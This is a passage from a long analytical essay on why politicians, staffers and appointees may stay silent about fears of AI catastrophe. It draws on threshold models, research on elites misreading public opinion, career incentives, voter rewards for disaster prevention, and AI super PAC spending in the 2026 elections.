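In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how much can depend on one person. Suppose ten legislators all fear an AI catastrophe, and each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak before she will. Adams's threshold is 0, Brown's is 1, Clark's is 2, and so on up to Jones's, which is 9.

Adams speaks publicly first because she doesn't need anyone else to have done so. Brown needs one colleague to go first, so she speaks next. Clark needs two, so Clark follows. This continues until Jones sees that nine colleagues have spoken and becomes the tenth.

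If Brown's threshold were 2 instead of 1, perhaps because a newspaper once made fun of her, Adams would still speak, but nobody would join her. Brown and Clark would each need two colleagues to go first, and everyone else would need more than two.

All ten legislators believe what they believed before, and their average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. But a reporter would describe the original group as an alarmed legislature and the altered group as a legislature with one eccentric member.

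| Change to the original example | Thresholds | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Brown's threshold rises to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Brown's rises to 2, but a respected outsider speaks and counts as a colleague | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Adams retires | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| Each legislator counts only her own party | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 in one party; 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 in the other | 1 |
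| Only Adams believes in the risk | 0, and nine who will never speak | 1 |

When one official speaks up, ten may therefore share the worry, or only that one. Silence is poor evidence of how many people believe something, so it gives little support to either a campaigner's claim that most officials are privately worried or a sceptic's claim that nobody cares.

Public statements can also be a poor guide to what people believe. Jones spoke because nine others had, and she might have had no view of her own. Kuran, writing about the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, noted that people who had gone along with the old regimes soon pretended they had always opposed them. The rush of statements from members of Congress in September 2026 could overstate their fear for the same reason that earlier silence could have understated it.

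The example is deliberately sensitive to small changes. Brown's change matters only because nobody else has a threshold of 1. If Clark's threshold had been 1 instead of 2, she would have spoken after Adams, Brown would have followed Clark, and eventually all ten would have spoken. Real legislators also don't just count how many colleagues have spoken, since they give a party leader's word much more weight than a backbencher's. And because nobody can observe a threshold, someone can always invent a set of thresholds that fits whatever happened.

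### How badly politicians misjudge opinion

Pluralistic ignorance requires people to misjudge what others think. On many issues, politicians are surprisingly bad at reading other people's opinions, even though they depend on doing so.

Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 surveys from American state legislators and candidates for state legislatures in 2012 and 2014. About a fifth of those invited in 2014 replied. Each politician estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements about issues like guns and abortion. Broockman and Skovron compared these estimates with a survey of 56,200 members of the public.

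On all seven issues in the 2014 survey, politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were. Their largest error was on background checks for all gun sales, which they thought 48% of people in the average district supported, when 84% did. They put support for a ban on assault rifles at 39%, when it was 57%, and support for same-sex marriage at 50%, when it was also about 57%. Republicans made larger errors, but Democrats made them too. The politicians' estimates rose and fell with real differences between districts, but nearly all of them were off in the same direction, so the errors didn't cancel out.

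Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative group of constituents. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion.

Many politicians in other countries make the same error. Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 politicians face to face in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Averaged across issues, 81% overestimated how conservative the public was. Immigration was an exception, since Canadian and German politicians thought voters were more liberal about it than voters actually were. Conservatives in these countries weren't consistently more likely to contact politicians, so something else must be producing at least part of the error.

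Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because it is also a large danger that requires many people to act together. One of the six surveys in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) covered just over 100 US congressional staffers, mainly chiefs of staff and policy staff. The staffers underestimated how many Americans wanted the government to regulate carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Those who wanted regulation themselves gave higher estimates than those who didn't, but both groups guessed too low.

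For *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues (2026) emailed 6,074 German politicians and got 1,599 replies, some possibly from staff. Respondents underestimated how willing the public was to accept climate taxes and laws, though not public information measures. They also underestimated how many people would give up 1% of their income to fight climate change, by 29 percentage points compared with one national sample and 56 points compared with another. The two samples differ by about 27 points, almost as much as the smaller gap, so measured public opinion is a less reliable benchmark than these studies can make it seem.

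Civil servants can also misjudge public opinion. In *Second-Order Beliefs Among Citizens, Elected, and Unelected Political Elites*, Faleide and Nordø asked Norwegians whether most people supported a weekly meat-free day in canteens. Local politicians and central government officials both tended to underestimate support.

### Does any of this apply to AI?

These studies make it plausible that officials as a group could misjudge other people's opinions in the same direction. But they measured officials' beliefs about voters, and the theory of hidden fear is about officials' beliefs about colleagues. Legislators spend time with their colleagues, so they may judge their opinions much more accurately than they judge voters'. They may also judge them less accurately, because colleagues may have several reasons to hide their opinions that voters answering a pollster don't have.

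Politicians who think voters are more conservative than they really are won't necessarily misjudge how much voters worry about AI, and if they do, the error could go in either direction, because concern about AI is bipartisan, according to Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

People also tend to assume that others agree with them, an error in the opposite direction from pluralistic ignorance. *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, by Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, summarises a 2024 study of unelected American elites by the political scientists Furnas and LaPira. Those who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support for it by about ten percentage points, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about the same amount. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, an interview about the study, describes this effect as persistent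 and large, with less evidence that elites generally overestimate how conservative the public is.

If officials think about colleagues in the same way, a frightened staffer will overestimate how many others are frightened, which should make her more willing to speak. The staffers Mildenberger and Tingley studied did think this way, yet their guesses were still too low overall. We can't tell from these climate results whether officials underestimate their colleagues' fear of AI.

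Giving officials accurate data on public opinion might not change much. *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2021) reports two field experiments in which 2,346 sitting US legislators were invited to look at data on their constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked in one experiment and 2.3% in the other, according to a summary by PoliSciData, and those who looked became no more accurate about what their constituents thought.

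Giving people the information directly seems to work better. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* describes an experiment with 534 state legislators, who greatly overestimated how hostile the other party's voters were. Those who were given the true figures expressed less support for undemocratic practices. In a similar experiment on the American public, Mildenberger and Tingley told some respondents that 98% of Chinese people believe global warming is happening, and support for a climate agreement with China rose by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This effect was real but small, and neither experiment required participants to risk their careers.

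### Telling hidden fear from indifference

Officials may not be candid even in private. People have suggested to Soares that officials flatter campaigners, and Kuran's theory predicts this just as readily as it predicts silence, because an official at dinner with campaigners is under social pressure to agree with them. The next morning, the same official may tell an AI company's lobbyist that the doomsayers are hysterical. A lobbyist's report that she seemed frightened would be better evidence than a campaigner's, because the lobbyist was hoping to hear something else.

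A survey could test the theory more directly. Researchers would ask legislators how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, with a random half answering anonymously and the rest answering for publication under their own names. If the anonymous group were far more worried, that would mean officials were hiding their fear. There would be little hidden fear to explain if both groups were equally relaxed.

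An anonymous survey could ask officials whether they are worried about an AI catastrophe and what share of their colleagues they think are worried. If 60% said they were worried but the average guess was 10%, that would be pluralistic ignorance, in which people underestimate how many others share their view. If the average guess was also 60%, officials would already know that many colleagues shared their worry, and something else would be keeping them quiet, such as pressure from donors or party leaders.

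Some legislators won't trust a promise of anonymity, so political scientists can use a list experiment. Half the respondents see a list of four ordinary worries and report only how many they share. The other half see the same list with AI catastrophe added. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of respondents worry about AI catastrophe, though no individual has admitted to it.

The method needs a large sample. The pre-ChatGPT survey of US state legislators got answers from 129 offices. If answers typically vary by about one item, a sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 35 percentage points, so an estimate of 40% could mean a true figure anywhere from 5% to 75%. Even if all 535 members of Congress took part, the margin would be about 17 points.

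Officials' behaviour may be more revealing. Without risking ridicule, they can request a classified briefing on AI, assign a staffer to the subject, or support a testing requirement deep inside a defence bill. An official who is afraid but embarrassed should be doing some of this, while an indifferent one won't bother. The ranking member who doubted Coxon told Solender that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI, but also that "it would be a waste" to have staff learn about it extensively when a proposed select committee could do the work instead. An official who was secretly terrified would be unlikely to object to that use of staff time.

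A sudden change of tone is harder to interpret. If dozens of officials speak up within days of a colleague, and no new evidence has appeared, they were probably waiting for someone else to speak first. Coxon's post made it easier for officials to speak, but they also learned from it what AI developers believe, so those who spoke afterwards may have been hiding their fear for years or may have become afraid only that week.

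## What do careers in government and policy reward?

A legislator who predicts human extinction may lose her colleagues' respect, but they can't sack her. Most people who work on AI policy have less protection. They are aides, civil servants, appointees and fellows, and somebody else decides whether they keep their jobs and get the next ones.

### Who can end an official's career

A Senate staffer speaks for her senator. If she tells a reporter that AI might kill everyone, the senator will have to answer for a view he may not hold, and he can dismiss her more or less at will. So she either raises her fear with him or keeps it to herself. Staffers follow the same norm on other issues, such as farm subsidies.

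Civil servants have stricter rules and a better reason for them. Britain's Civil Service Code requires them to stay politically impartial and carry out ministers' decisions even when they disagree. A civil servant can tell a minister in writing that the plan for loss of control is hopeless, but she can't tell a newspaper, because ministers would stop asking for frank advice if their advisers might publish it. American officials have more freedom when they speak as private citizens. But in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, and a government AI scientist who warns the public about AI may struggle to show that she was speaking only as a citizen.

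Appointees serve for as long as a president or minister wants them. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government. The administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had only then realised he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave a milder account, thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying it had changed its mind (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

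Burns seems to have lost the job because of his old employer, not because of anything he said about extinction. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier, after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. But many technical people who worry about losing control of AI have worked at Anthropic or for groups close to it, so barring its former staff, for whatever reason, will keep some of them out of government.

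Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. By November, CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials told ABC News that staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. They requested anonymity to protect people still working there, so officials may keep quiet for their colleagues' sake even after they leave.

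Fellows and think-tank researchers have the least secure jobs. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them to work in a government office or think tank for a year or two. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) reports that most fellows earned $105,000 in 2023. AI companies pay far more. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This means that a fellow spends her placement among the people who will decide whether to hire her, and she may not want them to remember her for repeatedly raising the risk of extinction.

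### The stigma around safety money

A fellow who does bring it up faces another problem, which is that people may think a billionaire is paying her to say it.

In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing an AI catastrophe. According to a summary of the Politico report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had a fellow, as did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would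 steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind AI companies sooner. The Politico reporter, Brendan Bordelon, went on to write a series about such networks, according to *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*.

Lazzaro called the influence covert, though the funding was public. Open Philanthropy (2022) listed a grant of $2,869,940 for that year's fellows on its website, under the headings of biosecurity and risks from advanced AI. But somebody who meets an aide in a Senate office has no reason to look up who pays the aide's salary. The arrangement is legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, but Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight considers it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. His objection deserves some sympathy from anyone who would dislike an oil company's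 foundation paying the staff of an energy committee.

Horizon responds that neither it nor its donors tell fellows what to do. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told the Chronicle that it takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want a particular policy outcome. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) tells applicants that the host office directs all of a fellow's work. The fellows' views also vary. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI.

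This is a good answer to the charge that donors give orders, but a weaker one to the charge that they choose who gets to shape policy, because a donor who funds people who already agree with him doesn't need to instruct them. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), an otherwise hostile Washington Examiner article about Ben Buchanan, makes this point. Buchanan came to the Biden White House from a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. He helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that AI companies were shaping policy from the inside in this way. Buchanan replied that he followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had also used the 1970 law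 to hire AI experts. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

The attacks became cruder in November 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion to spend. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups with overlapping donors. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. He seems to be right. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The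 Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI in research by the Seismic Foundation, which itself campaigns on AI safety.

The Inquirer describes a decade of grants, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. When an official with that background warns about extinction, opponents can say that she is doing what her donors hoped she would do. Hiring Republicans doesn't help much. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes a document that accused the safety movement of retaining Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". On that reasoning, every Republican who joins makes the movement look more devious. Some people in the movement have the opposite suspicion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety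 practices, told the Inquirer that many of his allies risk being too close to AI companies.

Nobody has measured how many staff stay quiet for these reasons, but the incentive is clear enough. It is strongest for the staff who know the subject best, because they mostly learned it at organisations funded by the same few donors.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation goes wrong, its members can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving and try complaining first. A complaint carries more weight when the boss thinks the complainer might quit, but if the people who care most quit first, the organisation loses those most likely to complain.

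A worried official can resign and warn the public, or stay and argue with her superiors. She can also stay, say little even in private, and save her influence for a decision that matters.

Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* gives the best available account of what an insider can do. Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute and became its chief scientist. He recalls that within days of arriving he was checking the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. He writes that technical research often feeds into important policy choices, much of it behind the scenes, "and I assure you it is happening". Outsiders have to take his word for that, and he was recruiting for the institute when he wrote it. He was leaving the institute for family reasons, not in protest, and planned to start a research nonprofit.

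Suppose an adviser who stays has a 5% chance each year of changing a decision that matters, while a public resignation would have a single 10% chance. After a little over two years, staying gives her the better chance. She can also still resign later, but she couldn't easily return after resigning. A reader of a statement by the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument, that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions "at the cost of their public voice" while others stay independent and speak plainly. The insider can then stay silent and leave the warning to someone with less to lose.

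The arithmetic depends on keeping the job. An adviser who lasts as long as Fall did at CAISI has a chance of about 1%, not 10%. Even appointees in favour don't stay long. Sacks left the White House in 2026 for an outside advisory council, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was due to leave that June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). If an adviser thinks people could lose control of AI within three years, influence she is saving for her fifth year is worth very little.

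Hirschman saw a deeper problem among officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues learned what each doubter would say, let him say it, and ignored it. The more harm an organisation can do, the easier it is for an insider to believe that things would be even worse without her. Somebody who fears extinction can excuse almost any compromise this way, and the excuse gets stronger as the situation deteriorates, so by this reasoning she should never leave.

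An official who says she stays silent to keep her influence is convincing if she can point to something she has achieved with it, such as saving a test that the government would otherwise have dropped or writing a memo that changed a minister's mind, but not if she has gone years without using it. Before taking the job, she could guard against this by writing down what would make her resign and giving a copy to a friend.

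### McNamara's private advice

While Robert McNamara was US secretary of defense, from 1961 to 1968, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. He decided that this would be suicide and chose to argue against it in private. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he recalls speaking "very privately" to President Kennedy in late 1961, and later to President Johnson, and telling both that NATO should never use the weapons first. *In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDeMark, 1995) adds that he believed both presidents accepted the advice, but that none of the three could discuss it publicly because it contradicted NATO policy.

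In 1983, fifteen years after he left the Pentagon, McNamara argued publicly in *Military role of nuclear weapons* that nuclear weapons serve no military purpose except to deter an opponent from using them. The account of the private conversations is his own, and both presidents had died by the time he published it, so neither could confirm it.

If the story is true, his silence is easier to defend than most silence about AI. NATO's threat could deter a Soviet attack only while Moscow believed it, and a defense secretary who publicly called it suicidal would have weakened it. An official who says that AI companies may lose control of their systems doesn't undermine anything comparable.

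Private advice also suited the decision because only the president could order the first use of American nuclear weapons, so McNamara had to persuade one man at a time. Nobody can prevent an AI catastrophe by privately deciding not to cause one, because prevention would take laws, inspectors and probably agreements with other countries, all of which need public support. Even McNamara's private understanding bound nobody after Johnson left office, and NATO's policy stayed as it was.

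### Who speaks after leaving

If officials stay quiet because of their jobs, they should say more after leaving. The former national security officials who endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 seem to fit this pattern, though their comments, which Soares lists, vary widely in strength. Jon Wolfsthal, a former special assistant to the president, found it a "compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Fiona Hill, who worked on the National Security Council, called it an urgent plea to step back from self-annihilation. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote only that the issue demands attention, which even a sceptic of the risk could accept.

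Jack Shanahan, who set up the Pentagon's joint AI centre, said he was sceptical of the book's main claim, that current AI development will lead to extinction, but that this "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". His comment is the most useful of the set because he still wanted prudent steps against the worst outcomes.

These endorsements are weak evidence that the officials hid a fear while in office. Wolfsthal, Hill, Spaulding and Shanahan had all left government by the end of 2020. ChatGPT did not exist yet and few people in Washington discussed superintelligence, so the four may have formed their views later. The endorsements do suggest that former officials risk little by speaking, since none of them needs a minister's permission or a senator's goodwill.

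Christiano's case is more recent and less clear-cut. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and then evaluated advanced models at CAISI and its predecessor. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) warns of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", after which most people could die. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and described the numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

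The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* describes him as a former CAISI official. But according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he was still there as a senior technical adviser and would recuse himself from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. So he spoke while he still held a government post, though he had given up the part of it most relevant to his warning.

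He may also have changed his mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) calls him a longtime believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In his statement, he says he "now" believes in the danger because of recent progress. Some of his earlier restraint may therefore have been honest optimism. One commenter thought he had given up his public voice years before to work with the government, and both explanations could be true.

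Leaving a company can also restrict what people say. When readers asked, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and that he had never discussed it publicly. He had no OpenAI shares when he joined the government, so he didn't stand to lose any by talking. Commenters also noticed that he had softened his writing because he was now a director, and one suggested that readers work out for themselves what he would otherwise have written.

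## What do voters and campaign donors reward?

Legislators keep their jobs by winning elections, so a legislator who fears an AI catastrophe will want to know whether voters would reward her for trying to prevent it and whether anybody would spend money to defeat her.

### Why prevention wins few votes

Voters are unlikely to thank officials for passing a law that prevents an AI catastrophe, because they never see the disaster it prevented. They may even conclude that the danger was imaginary. The benefit may also come after the next election, when someone else holds the seat.

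Politicians have the same problem with floods and hurricanes, where researchers can measure it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They totalled federal disaster spending in each county over the three years before each election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They then compared each county with itself over time, allowing for the national swing, local disaster damage, and the previous vote for the president's party.

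Healy and Malhotra found that spending on disaster relief won votes, but they detected no such effect for spending on preparedness. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per resident gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, and they estimated that the government could win one extra vote for about $27,000.

Yet preparedness saved much more money than it cost. The government spent about $670 million on it over two presidential terms, so 1% more would have cost $6.7 million and cut damage in the next term by an estimated 0.105%, or about $49 million. On average, each dollar would therefore have saved a little over $7 within one term, and about $15 in all on the study's assumptions about interest rates and how fast flood defences wear out. If officials had already built the most useful defences, the next dollar would save less. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent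 about $3 billion each year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

The study can't completely rule out that presidents sent relief to places where they already expected to gain votes. Counties that had supported the president's party got more relief, though Healy and Malhotra controlled for past support.

The study found little support for the idea that voters fail to reward preparedness because they are short-sighted. Voters ignored even the projects that began and ended within one presidential term. This test is imperfect, because a levee finished in 1994 may not hold back a flood until 2001. The form of the spending seemed to matter more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but gave no detectable credit for shared relief such as clearing debris.

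Like a levee, an AI safety law protects everyone but doesn't give voters money the way a relief cheque does. Its sponsor is in some ways worse off than a levee builder. People in a river town remember the last flood, but voters have no past AI catastrophe to remember, and rich companies don't usually campaign against levees as they do against AI safety laws. A president who neglected flood defences could also still win votes by handing out relief after a flood, but that would be impossible after human extinction.

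### Broad support, low salience

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI rules. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The question is fairly demanding because it mentions this tradeoff. But it also combines safety with data security, so someone who worries only about leaked medical records could agree.

AI seems to have low salience, meaning that few people think of it unprompted. Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended (Gallup, 2026), so respondents have to think of an answer themselves. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Only 1% named the advancement of computers or technology, the closest category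 to AI, and in July the figure rounded to zero.

Those numbers probably understate concern about AI a little. Somebody who expects a chatbot to take her job might answer "unemployment". The September poll also began on the first of the month, so it may have missed some of the alarm about extinction that followed. Even so, a legislator can usually ignore an issue that 80% of people support but only 1% bring up.

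Suppose 300,000 people vote in a typical congressional district. Of those, 240,000 want AI rules, but only 3,000 would name technology as the country's biggest problem. Some of those 3,000 already vote for the incumbent or would never vote for her. She can oppose the rules and lose very few votes, though in a close race 3,000 votes could be enough to beat her.

In surveys the Seismic Foundation ran in five countries in June 2025, the public ranked existential risk lowest among its AI worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. That is similar to the share in Seismic's survey who worry about AI's effect on jobs (57%) or relationships (60%). Many people therefore express concern about catastrophe when pollsters ask about it separately, even though the public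 ranks it below other AI worries.

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages covering six themes on 1,063 Americans, to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. The paper's abstract says this was true across all demographics, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth out of six.

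This method can only rank messages against each other, so the message that came last could still have moved people. Each theme had three messages, so a single badly written one can lower a whole theme's ranking, as happened with mental health. Several of the researchers also work for Seismic, which was looking for an alternative to talking about extinction.

A March 2026 trial by the research group Social Change Lab also found that extinction was a relatively weak motivator. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, human extinction scored 14. Job losses scored only 58, though, and the two experiments had few other results in common.

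AI has become an election issue mainly through data centres, which use land, water and electricity in the places where voters live. In the November 2026 midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Opposition to data centres also helped shape key races, according to Chow (2026), *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

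A worried official could use that anger to get AI onto the agenda, but it might not lead to the rules she wants. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears a popular movement would drop extinction risk for causes that draw bigger crowds. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that safety advocates will lose out if they stay away from electoral politics. Leicht's worry seems justified, at least for individual legislators. A legislator who blocks a data centre has pleased the voters who care most about AI, and may feel no pressure to act on loss of control.

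### Who is paying

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, co-founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. By the spring of 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

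Leading the Future supports some politicians who want AI regulation. Axios' *Scoop* reports that it endorsed three House Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who had all said that AI needs rules. Its main target is state regulation, and Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes AI super PACs as trying to punish the lawmakers who push for it. A member of Congress who gives a speech about extinction and supports a weak federal law might therefore have less to fear from Leading the Future than a state legislator who never mentions extinction but writes a strong bill.

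Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. It consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps to lead it, told Axios that it had more than $50 million in the bank that spring. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, and it had disclosed only Anthropic.

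*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money couldn't be spent on elections. The condition may make less difference than it seems, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up money for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

So a legislator who supports AI safety rules can attract money as well as opposition, but the money doesn't come from a neutral source. Anthropic sells advanced AI, so an opponent can say that she is doing one AI company's bidding against another. Horizon's fellows have a similar problem with Open Philanthropy.

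Innovation Council Action, a group backed by David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help. Some of the spending is hard to trace. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

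### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which makes developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025. By then, Bores was running to succeed retiring Rep. Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th Congressional District, and Leading the Future had made him its top target.

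It spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of campaign filings gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. Bores finished second in the June 2026 primary to another Democratic assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future would want other legislators to take this loss as a warning, because the industry had spent millions against a politician who wrote an AI safety law. But the side supporting him had nearly twice as much money, so the result can't show that the larger budget wins. Lasher, who won, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* points out. So if Leading the Future spent its $8.1 million to elect a congressman who would oppose AI safety rules, it didn't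 succeed.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Leading the Future didn't celebrate his loss, which Calvin took as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny.

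Both men have reasons to say so. Candidates who start in single digits often rise as voters learn their names, and Public First's $15 million must have bought a lot of name recognition. One would need to see the same race without the attacks to know how much they helped or hurt him.

Lasher and Bores both supported the law, but Leading the Future attacked Bores, who was the law's public face, and not Lasher. A cautious legislator could draw the narrower lesson that co-sponsoring an AI safety bill is safe but leading the effort to pass one is dangerous. If enough officials think that way, nobody may be willing to write a bill that dozens would support.

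Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He attacked AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state Senate, and won in June.

### AI money in the November midterms

The AI networks became much more careful after the primaries, on which they had spent $50.7 million. By Sledge's count, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent.

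Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. This was their largest spending on a competitive race. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

The table lists seven races that drew AI money. The results and spending figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Her figure for the South Carolina spending is lower than Stan's.

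| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
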